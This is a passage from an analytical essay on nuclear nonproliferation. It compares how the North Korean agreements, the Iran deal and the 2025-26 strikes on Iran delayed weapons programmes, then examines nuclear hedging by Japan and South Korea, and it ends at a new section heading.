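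In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the following month the consortium decided to stop the oil deliveries. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the reactor. By the end of the month it had removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and by the end of February 2003 it had the reactor running again. It said that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods by the middle of the year. Reversing the eight-year freeze had taken about two and a half months at the reactor and about six at the reprocessing plant. North Korea tested its first weapon in October 2006.

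The eight-year pause in construction did have one lasting effect. The two unfinished reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of weapons a year, decayed while they stood idle, and North Korea never completed them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, saw one of them in January 2004 and found it badly deteriorated. Although the negotiators had planned only a pause, its effect on the half-built reactors was close to that of demolition.

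After the 2006 test, six governments negotiated a stronger version. North Korea shut Yongbyon down again in July 2007, and in November American technicians began supervising 11 steps to disable the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the plant that made reactor fuel. The steps included cutting pipes, removing drive mechanisms and taking out the inside of the reactor's cooling tower. American officials chose them so that North Korea would need about a year to undo them. On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the empty tower in front of foreign television crews.

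The televised demolition of the cooling tower had little value as arms control. North Korea had completed only eight of the 11 disablement steps when the process stalled over how to verify its declaration, and the used fuel had again stayed at Yongbyon. After the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors on 14 April and said on 25 April that it had started reprocessing. It later claimed to have finished by the end of August. The year's delay therefore did little to keep the most important material, the used fuel, from being reprocessed.

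The reactor stayed off for longer than the planned year. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart it, and satellite images showed signs of operation in August, five years after the cooling tower was demolished. It had replaced the tower with a system that drew cooling water from the river. The five-year gap overstates what the disablement achieved, because most of the delay was North Korea's choice and the restart took less than five months once announced.

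By then North Korea had another route to a bomb. In November 2010 it showed Hecker a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges inside the fuel plant that American technicians had helped to disable. His hosts said they had begun the work in April 2009. The disablement agreement had covered the three known plutonium facilities but left the engineers free to do other work.

### The Iran deal and the one-year breakout

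Shipping Iran's nuclear industry out of the country was not a realistic option, and Iran insisted on keeping enrichment. In July 2015 it agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American negotiators judged the limits by their combined effect on breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough fissile material for one weapon. They wanted it to be at least a year, so that governments could detect an attempt and respond with sanctions or force before it succeeded. Some proposals for limiting AI use the same idea.

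The calculation is simple in outline. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in units of "separative work", and:

*breakout time ≈ separative work still to be done ÷ separative work the centrifuges do each month*

A limit on centrifuges lengthens the time a state needs to make material for a weapon, because it slows enrichment. Limiting the stock of enriched uranium and its enrichment level also lengthens that time, because less of the work has already been done. If a state's centrifuges need 12 months to make material for one weapon from natural uranium, they need only three when three-quarters of the work has already been done on its stock.

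Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. A perfect plant would remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach the JCPOA's limit of 3.67%. Only 35 atoms would be left at 20%, about 12 at 60%, and about eight at 90%, which is weapons grade. Going from 60% to 90% therefore means removing only four more atoms. Real plants lose some uranium-235, and the effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but a state with a stock at 60% has done nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

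The JCPOA limited both Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and its stock of enriched uranium. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type, at its main plant at Natanz. It kept another 1,044 at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but could not enrich uranium there. Its stock could not exceed 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. When enriched to 3.67%, that amount includes about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in the IAEA's significant quantity, so Iran could not have made a weapon's worth of material from the stock alone.

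The table shows how these limits changed the figures, and what happened to them later.

| | Mid-2015 | Under the JCPOA, from January 2016 | June 2025, before the strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 | About 22,000 |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | At most 203 kg | 9,875 kg |
| Highest level produced | 5% (20% until January 2014) | 3.67% | 60% |
| Breakout time | Two to three months | About one year | Probably less than a week |

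Iran met the stock limit mainly by shipping about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. It stored the surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal, so they stayed in the country and in working order.

The deal also closed the plutonium route. Iran had been building a heavy-water reactor near Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. In January 2016 it removed the reactor's core vessel and filled the openings with concrete. The other parties agreed to help Iran build a new core that would produce much less plutonium. Iran promised to send the used fuel abroad, and not to reprocess spent fuel for 15 years.

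Breakout time covers only plants that inspectors know about, so the negotiators also had to make a secret plant difficult to build. The IAEA could monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mines and mills for 25. Iran would have had to hide an entire supply chain to build a secret enrichment plant.

Critics objected that the main limits expired. Most of the restrictions on centrifuges lasted ten years, and the limits on the uranium stock lasted 15. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero in the deal's later years. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also terminates all its own provisions ten years after the deal's adoption on 18 October 2015. Supporters replied that ten years of warning was worth having,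 and that the NPT and its inspections would still apply afterwards.

### From withdrawal to war

The deal broke down before its expiry dates mattered much. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops.

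When Iran reversed the deal, it could reinstall stored centrifuges and build better ones because it had kept its engineers and factories. It had more difficulty with the Arak reactor, where destroying a component had a longer-lasting effect than putting equipment into storage. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, claimed in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for the old core, but the reactor was still unfinished and unfuelled when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

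On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Fordow reportedly lies at least 80 metres underground, while the heaviest American conventional bomb reportedly penetrates about 60. American aircraft dropped 12 of these bombs above a ventilation shaft that carried the blast down to the centrifuge hall, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At Isfahan the United States used cruise missiles to collapse tunnel entrances, because much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was thought to be inside.

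Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would stay in the NPT, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom had already asked for the old UN sanctions to return. The sanctions took effect on 28 September (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025), three weeks before the Security Council resolution would have expired. In November Iran cancelled a plan to restart inspections that it had agreed with the IAEA in Cairo.

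American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior officials, according to Bulin (2026), who summarised Reuters reporting for the Ukrainian site Babel. The campaign concentrated on conventional military targets, though Israel hit several nuclear sites. The heaviest fighting ended with a ceasefire in April.

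A second agreement lasted three weeks. On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July. These details come from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. According to CSIS, the memorandum also committed Iran to keep its programme unchanged until the final deal. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

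### Iran's remaining material

The IAEA's last reliable figures for Iran's enriched uranium date from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency's report of 4 June 2026, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg that day, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. This fits a warning by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, in an interview reported in PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, that the material could yield up to ten bombs. Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

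Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the uranium is now, or whether all of it survived. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026), Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that it was still near Isfahan. Before the 2026 war, the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance there in satellite images. Iran may have been recovering the material, doing routine repairs, or trying to deceive analysts it knew were watching. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* raises the possibility of deception about earlier activity at the site.

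The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports, citing the IAEA's November document, that the agency cannot locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium in addition to the 60% stock. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. The IAEA now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material. This reflects its lack of access and does not mean it has found a diversion.

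### Iran's plants and people

The damage to Iran's enrichment plants is much clearer. The IAEA assesses that the 2025 attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material, including all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies satellite images of nuclear sites, concluded that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the group found "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. Its president, David Albright, a former inspector, told Iran International in June 2026 that Iran was not enriching uranium.

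Albright may well be right, but the IAEA cannot confirm it. Inspectors have not visited the centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they do not know how many machines Iran made in the four years before the strikes or whether it hid any. They also do not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared just before the war. The IAEA had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Iran says the plant has since been attacked, but has not said whether it held any uranium.

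Much of the remaining concern is about Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about two kilometres from Natanz. Iran announced in 2020 that it was building a centrifuge assembly hall nearby, after suspected sabotage of an above-ground workshop. In July 2026 Israeli intelligence claimed that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain after the 2025 war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* notes that the site had not been attacked in either the 2025 campaign or the fighting that began in February 2026.

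CSIS analysts compared six years of radar and optical images and found more road activity there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Workers had hardened the tunnel entrances and were clearing excavated rock, which suggests that they had moved from digging to building inside. The analysts could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim. They doubted that the site was ready for enrichment because construction was continuing and there were no extra guards. Construction continued while the June memorandum was in force, although Iran had promised to keep its programme unchanged.

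The location of the centrifuges matters more than their number. Iran needed thousands of them to enrich natural uranium to 60%, but so little work remains to reach weapons grade that a plant far smaller than Natanz could finish it. Iran's breakout time could be short if it has kept a small working plant and can reach the 60% stock, but if it has lost every centrifuge, breakout would take as long as building new ones. No published evidence settles which is true, so any single figure for Iran's current breakout time is a guess.

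Expertise is harder still to measure. Israel killed many Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers in 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) argues that the killings removed experienced managers and knowledge that existed only in people's heads, so Iran would now have more trouble building the weapon itself. In May 2026 the same group reported a major setback to the sites and staff for weapons work (Vilches Arguello, 2026). "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," Albright told Reuters (2026). Nobody has published a way of checking how much know-how the surviving staff have. Western governments believe that Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, which gave it time to train people and write things down.

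### How long the strikes delayed Iran

Just after the June 2025 strikes, estimates of the setback to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to many years. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several. Grossi thought Iran could start enriching again in a "matter of months". The Pentagon estimated a setback of one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". Some of these estimates came from officials who had ordered or supported the attacks and had an interest in reporting a long setback.

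They were also estimating different things. Grossi meant the time to restart enrichment, which is several steps short of a weapon. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* adds that American analysts usually estimate the time to a weapon that Iran could deliver, while Israeli analysts estimate the time to a crude device. Two agencies could therefore agree about the damage and still give very different dates.

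American intelligence estimates provide the most useful before-and-after comparison because they used roughly the same measure each time. Before the June 2025 strikes, the agencies estimated that Iran could build a weapon within three to six months. After the strikes, they estimated nine to 12 months. The estimate was still nine to 12 months in May 2026, after the main fighting of the second war, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which cites three sources who spoke to Reuters. The White House replied that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The estimate probably did not change because, as Bulin relays, a longer delay would require destroying or removing the highly enriched uranium.

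Albright is more optimistic about the strikes. He thinks Iran could once have built a weapon within months but would now need at least a year to attempt one, with much less certainty that it would work. The two assessments are closer than the public argument suggests, since both put Iran roughly a year away and neither supports a claim that the programme is gone.

### Whether force lasts longer than agreement

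Force has destroyed equipment that agreements left intact. The JCPOA left thousands of surplus centrifuges in storage, and Iran later put centrifuges back into service. The strikes wrecked the machines, along with plants that Iran had spent two decades building. Iran cannot reuse a destroyed centrifuge when an agreement expires or an American president changes his mind. Grossi thought that Iran would be able to enrich again within months, but 17 months after the strikes nobody had published proof that it was doing so. North Korea's history also supports the case for force, since it signed agreements in 1994 and 2007, kept its plants, and now has nuclear weapons.

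But within six months of the JCPOA, Iran had shipped out almost all its enriched uranium, and inspectors had counted what was left. After two bombing campaigns, the stock of 60% enriched uranium is unaccounted for. The deal removed most of the material and left the centrifuges, while the strikes did roughly the opposite. For a country that can make its own centrifuges, 60% enriched uranium is probably more dangerous to leave behind than the machines, because it preserves years of enrichment work in a form that a lorry can carry.

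The length of the delay is not an argument for force either. The strikes added six months to the American estimate of the time Iran would need to build a weapon. The JCPOA added nine or ten months to breakout time and kept that gain for about three and a half years. The first figure covers the whole weapon and the second only the material for it, so they do not show exactly how much better the deal was. But if Iran had needed a year for the material alone, a weapon would have taken at least a year, which is no shorter than the estimate after the strikes.

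Each method also changed what other governments could see. Under the JCPOA, inspectors would probably have noticed a breakout attempt early in the year it required. Iran now has perhaps nine to 12 months of work ahead of it, and most of its sites are not being inspected. American and Israeli intelligence agencies found its scientists and plants in 2025 and may find the next ones, but they have to search more widely than inspectors, who could start from a list of sites.

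Iran has also adapted to the bombing. The Pickaxe Mountain site is built in granite, its U-shaped tunnel entrances would stop a missile from flying straight in, and its engineers know how the United States attacked Fordow. CSIS thinks that even the largest American bombs might fail to destroy it and that bombing Iran every few months would be unsustainable. Bombing may limit the programme only while someone is willing to repeat it, as the JCPOA did only while both sides observed it.

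Force therefore does not always produce a more lasting result than agreement. The most durable result of the three came from Libya, which gave up its equipment, drawings and fresh reactor fuel in about three months under an agreement that has held for more than 22 years. Removing these items mattered more than signing the agreement; North Korea, for example, signed two agreements but kept its fuel rods. The threat of force may have helped, since Gaddafi announced his decision nine months after the invasion of Iraq, though he had also wanted relief from sanctions for years. Libya had far less to lose than Iran, so the Libyan agreement does not show that Iran would accept the same terms.

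Attacks can also make the next agreement harder to reach. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran twice while negotiations were under way, and Iranian officials have cited this as a reason to refuse talks. A government that expects an attack whether or not it cooperates has less reason to reveal where its uranium is. Supporters of the strikes can argue that Iran was already hiding things, and the IAEA's board had found the country in breach of its obligations the day before the first attack.

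In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections could not resume while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. Grossi proposed that Iran let inspectors back in gradually. On 12 November, the day before Grossi's report circulated, Trump suggested that he did not need a deal to end the war.

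## Japan and South Korea: states that could build weapons and have not

By the IAEA's measure, Japan has enough separated plutonium on its own territory for more than 1,200 weapons, yet nobody has treated it as Iran was treated. South Korea has a large nuclear power industry and a nuclear-armed enemy on its border, and it once had a weapons programme, but it may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel without American consent. Both belong to the NPT, and neither has ever built a weapon. They have renounced the option of building one, but how firmly depends on their governments' intentions.

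### Capability and intent

Hedging differs from latent capability because it involves intent. Levite introduced the idea in *Never Say Never Again*, a 2002–03 article on why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. He gave the United States most of the credit for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint. He also identified a strategy "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback", which he called nuclear hedging. In his account, a government that only appears to keep the option of building weapons can also be hedging.

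*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) places hedging on a scale from a peaceful nuclear industry to a finished arsenal. The times it gives are rough estimates.

| Stage | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, with no plan for weapons | More than two years |
| Hedging | An option it created deliberately and can still drop | More than six months |
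| Threshold | A programme covering fissile material, basic weapons work and delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Finished but separate components, and improvised delivery | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |

Japan does not fit the scale, on which capability and intent increase together. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop weapons "within a matter of months", the timescale of a threshold state. But they find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, and by that measure Japan would belong in the top row.

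The political scientist Vipin Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) treats hedging as one of four strategies, alongside racing for a bomb, building one in secret and building one under a great power's protection. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, divides hedgers into three kinds by what holds them back. Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have relevant technology but have not turned it towards weapons. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and Germany, rely on an ally and keep the option of building a weapon in case it abandons them. Hard hedgers, such as Sweden and Switzerland during the Cold War, took a position that the Arms Control Association's review of the book describes as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". They had no ally's guarantee of protection and lacked a domestic consensus for building a weapon.

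Narang's categories may help identify intent. An insurance hedger should do more to shorten its path to a weapon when its ally looks less reliable, while a country that only wants electricity should not. Technical evidence can be more direct. Levite and Dalton mention enrichment above 20%, which has few peaceful uses, and experiments in imploding heavy metals. A reprocessing plant is much weaker evidence, because a power company might want one too. Statements by officials are also evidence, though a politician may talk about a nuclear option to win votes or worry an ally.

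### What Japan has

Japan had 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8, because Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel there for reprocessing. The other 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, up from 8.6 a year earlier, after France turned some of the plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel and shipped it to a Japanese power station. Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium in 2025.

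Most of the plutonium in Japan is in MOX powder or fresh fuel, so a weapons programme would first have to separate it from the uranium. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could do this and make the metal components in one to three weeks. About 67% of the plutonium consists of fissile isotopes, whereas weapons-grade plutonium normally contains about 93% plutonium-239. The Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026) nonetheless calls the stock weapons-grade.

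Japan also enriches uranium for reactor fuel in a centrifuge plant at Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. It began building a large reprocessing plant there in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997, but World Energy reports repeated delays, and the plant is still not in commercial operation. Japan has advanced fighter aircraft and decades of experience with space rockets. Its large H-2 rocket would make a poor missile because, as an essay from the Nautilus Institute points out, crews must spend hours loading its liquid hydrogen and oxygen shortly before launch. The smaller Epsilon rocket uses solid fuel and would be a better starting point, though Japan would still need to develop a warhead that could survive re-entry.

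### What holds Japan back

Japan's best-known restraint is the three non-nuclear principles, which Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced in 1967. They state that Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into its territory. The principles are policy rather than law, although a separate law limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. Since 1957 the government has held that Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war, does not forbid nuclear weapons solely for self-defence, as *Could pacifist Japan ever arm itself with nuclear weapons?* explains.

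IAEA safeguards cover all of Japan's nuclear material, and in June 2026 the agency again drew its broader conclusion for the country. Nuclear material in large plants is difficult to account for exactly. In 2025, the plutonium measured at Japan's reprocessing sites was 3.2 kg less than the records showed, a difference of less than half of one significant quantity. Measurement error or plutonium sticking to the equipment could explain it.

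The public also supports the principles. In an April 2026 Asahi Shimbun poll, 75% of respondents wanted to keep them and 21% wanted to revise them (Johnson, 2026, *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). In December 2025, a senior official who advises Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security caused an uproar by saying he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons.

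Takaichi's government is nevertheless reviewing the policy. She had long wanted to change the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan before she took office. In October 2026 she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). The leading option in November was to keep all three principles but allow weapons into the country in an emergency, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). North Korea's state news agency called this a step towards a Japanese arsenal. But the exception would concern visits by American ships carrying nuclear weapons, and a Japanese foreign minister had suggested much the same in 2010, according to Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang*. The ban on making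 or possessing weapons would not change.

The US alliance is the main reason Japan has not built nuclear weapons. A promise of American nuclear protection gives Japan much of what its own weapons would provide, and Japan would risk losing that protection by building them. Japanese officials have studied the option several times. A study for Sato's government in the late 1960s concluded that Japan could make a few plutonium weapons, but that arming itself would be expensive, isolate it diplomatically and still leave its crowded cities vulnerable. A Defence Agency study in 1995 also rejected the idea, warning of damage to the alliance and the NPT. Dalton (2019), in *Policy Implications of Nuclear Hedging*, observes that none of the studies that became public was followed by a decision to go further.

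### A screwdriver's turn or five years

Paul Leventhal, an American campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, once said Japan was little more than "a screwdriver away" from a bomb. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a specialist blog, collected this remark along with several others that put Japan about six months from a weapon, and called the six-month idea "crazy". In the same month as the blog post, the Sankei Shimbun newspaper described an internal Japanese government paper, which estimated that building a prototype warhead would take three to five years, 200–300 billion yen and several hundred engineers.

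On Levite and Dalton's scale, a state is a screwdriver's turn away when it has manufactured the components of a device and prepared a way to deliver it. Nobody has published evidence that Japan has done either. Leventhal's phrase describes Japan's plutonium much better than its ability to make weapons. Like South Africa, Japan has a breakout time of effectively zero, but if it decided to arm, it would start without a known weapon design, tested explosives or a workshop for making plutonium cores.

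The other estimates differ partly because they have different endpoints. A crude device that fits in a lorry needs much less work than a reliable missile warhead, and a force that could survive an attack, probably on submarines, would take longer still. Estimates also depend on how much preparation Japan is assumed to have done in secret, how many people it would assign to the work, and whether it would test the weapon. Officials may assume ordinary budgets and safety rules, while outsiders may imagine a national emergency in which neither applies.

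The type of plutonium adds to the disagreement. Plutonium from power reactors gives off more heat than weapons-grade plutonium. It also emits more stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with this kind of plutonium in 1962, which casts doubt on a claim quoted in the Nautilus essay that no country has ever tried to make a weapon with it. Specialists still argue about how closely the plutonium in the 1962 device resembled the plutonium in modern spent fuel.

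Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, told the Korea Economic Institute that he thinks Japan could assemble a uranium weapon in six months to a year, but that a plutonium weapon would probably take up to two years. Plutonium would likely take longer, even though Japan has tonnes of it, because it requires implosion, while a uranium weapon can use the simple gun design that South Africa chose. Hecker's range of several months to two years is more credible than either Leventhal's remark or a firm figure of five years, but it is still one expert's judgement of work that Japan has never attempted.

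### South Korea: a programme stopped under pressure

President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some troops from South Korea. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials found out, pressed France to stop the sale, and warned Seoul that it was risking the alliance and its civil nuclear industry. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant in 1976. Dalton dates the end of the weapons effort to the early 1980s, after continued US pressure and the change of government that followed Park's assassination.

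In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about nuclear experiments it had not declared. Its scientists had separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to about 77%. They produced less than a gram of each material, far too little for a weapon. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. The government said it had not authorised the work, but Dalton notes that the disclosures raised suspicions that Seoul had never entirely lost interest in the bomb.

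South Korea now has many reactors and much spent fuel, but no industrial enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its civil nuclear agreement with the United States, known as the 123 Agreement, requires American consent to enrich or reprocess. Japan obtained advance consent to reprocess in 1988, and South Koreans have long complained about the difference. Hecker estimates that South Korea would need more than two years just to produce fissile material. Ankit Panda, another nuclear specialist interviewed by the Korea Economic Institute, thinks it may be ahead of Japan in the research needed for the weapon itself. South Korea also has powerful conventional ballistic missiles, including some launched from submarines.

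The limits began to loosen after President Lee Jae Myung met President Trump in October 2025. In a joint document the next month, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, and the two countries agreed to discuss enrichment and reprocessing. They held their first talks in June 2026 and planned a second round for July, but still had no date for it in October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). Later that month, an American official said there were "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

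Nuclear-powered submarines could bring South Korea closer to a weapon, depending on who supplies the fuel. South Korea would acquire the enrichment capability that the 123 Agreement now restricts if it enriched the fuel itself, but not if the United States delivered the fuel ready-made. Naval fuel would also need special arrangements with inspectors. The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026) reports that in September South Korea notified the IAEA that it wanted to discuss Article 14 of its safeguards agreement. This article lets a state take material out of normal safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the NPT allows, such as propulsion. The government hopes to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s, so the supplier and enrichment level are still undecided.

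Public support for nuclear weapons is much stronger in South Korea than in Japan. Most polls in recent years have found a clear majority in favour of a national arsenal, although support fell in some when the question mentioned sanctions or damage to the alliance. Interest in latent capability was once mainly among conservatives but now extends across the main parties, according to the Korea Economic Institute. Levite and Dalton point out that many politicians and some former officials openly want this capability for its value to a weapons programme. Their statements are better evidence of a wish to hedge than South Korea's existing plants are, though the government says it wants fuel for power stations and submarines.

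### Latent capability as leverage on an ally

A state can use its latent capability to bargain with an ally as well as to worry an enemy. The United States does not want its allies to build nuclear weapons, so an ally that could build them can offer not to in return for stronger protection. IRSEM, a French defence research institute, describes Japan's latent capability as this kind of leverage. The Cipher Brief says the capability also gives the United States a reason to keep reassuring Japan.

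Both countries have obtained American reassurance after raising the possibility of building nuclear weapons. In January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test, Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told President Lyndon Johnson that he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. Johnson promised that the United States would defend Japan. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build its own weapons. That April the United States agreed to consult Seoul regularly about nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. American officials also had their own reasons to reassure both allies, so it is hard to tell how much these statements influenced them.

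The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that this kind of bargaining works best for states with a moderate ability to build nuclear weapons. A state with little capability cannot convincingly threaten to build one. A state that is very close to a weapon can make the threat, but it has trouble convincing anyone that it will stop once it gets what it wants, because it could resume so quickly.

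Park's programme went wrong for a different reason: South Korea depended on American troops, loans and nuclear technology, so the United States could threaten it with greater losses than it could threaten in return. Seoul's position has improved, but its main source of leverage in the present talks seems to be money. It has promised $350 billion of investment in exchange for lower American tariffs, and a deputy foreign minister told lawmakers that investment was "closely linked to security matters". South Korean commentators also appeal to fairness. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) objects that Washington is willing to let Saudi Arabia pursue enrichment while restricting an ally.

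If the United States stopped objecting to Japan or South Korea building a bomb, doing so would be easier, but threatening to do so would no longer give them leverage. Trump has sometimes suggested that he would accept nuclear-armed allies, and Hecker says that many of the disadvantages for Japan and South Korea would go away without an American backlash. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) consider the case for letting selected allies go nuclear "extremely weak", partly because its supporters fail to distinguish a transition that Washington manages from one it does not.

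If Japan or South Korea threatens to build nuclear weapons to influence the United States, China, Russia and North Korea hear the threat too. If either country clearly began to build a weapon, its rivals would have a reason to attack before it finished, as Russia would have had in Ukraine's case. Iran's experience has made that danger harder to dismiss, although neither Japan nor South Korea is as isolated as Iran was. Richard Samuels, a Japan specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Korea Economic Institute that the Chinese and the Russians are the people who would have to be convinced.

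### Whether these states are hedging at all

Samuels and Schoff repeat Levite's description of Japan as "the most salient example of nuclear hedging" and think Japan has kept "viable—and unconcealed" options for decades. But Dalton concluded in 2019 that neither Japan nor South Korea had taken the steps that would turn latent capability into more active hedging. Levite (2019) urges analysts to consider alternative explanations for apparent weapons activity.

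Japan has a good civilian explanation for its plutonium stockpile. It has few energy resources and planned to recycle plutonium in a special type of reactor. That reactor failed, and after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 Japan shut down the ordinary reactors that could have burned some of the plutonium. Only 15 of its 54 reactors have restarted. Its power stations are also running out of room for spent fuel, with storage pools almost 80% full, according to KIOS's *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026). If Japan abandoned reprocessing, the government would have to find somewhere else to put that fuel. Japan also keeps more than three-quarters of its plutonium in Britain and France, which would be unlikely if it were secretly building up a reserve for weapons.

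The size of the stock can therefore be a misleading sign of intent. 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential* reports that in 2026 the head of a Chinese arms control association calculated that Japan had enough plutonium for several thousand warheads and accused Takaichi's government of seeking to build up its nuclear potential. The calculation is roughly right, but almost all of the stock existed before Takaichi took office.

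Some influential people in Japan have valued the option to build nuclear weapons. A 1969 foreign ministry policy paper recommended that Japan not acquire them for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued for keeping nuclear power partly because it would let Japan make a warhead quickly, though he said he did not want Japan to have the bomb. These statements do not show that Japan built its nuclear plants to create that option.

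Japan probably hedges in this limited sense, by keeping a nuclear industry it wanted anyway and valuing the weapons option that comes with it. How Japan runs its new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho could provide better evidence. Japan's policy since 2018 has been to reduce its plutonium stock, and a government interested only in energy would separate plutonium no faster than its reactors could use it. If Japan separated much more than that, especially as doubts about its alliance with the United States grew, the civil explanation would become much harder to believe.

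## Whether the knowledge of how to build weapons can be lost

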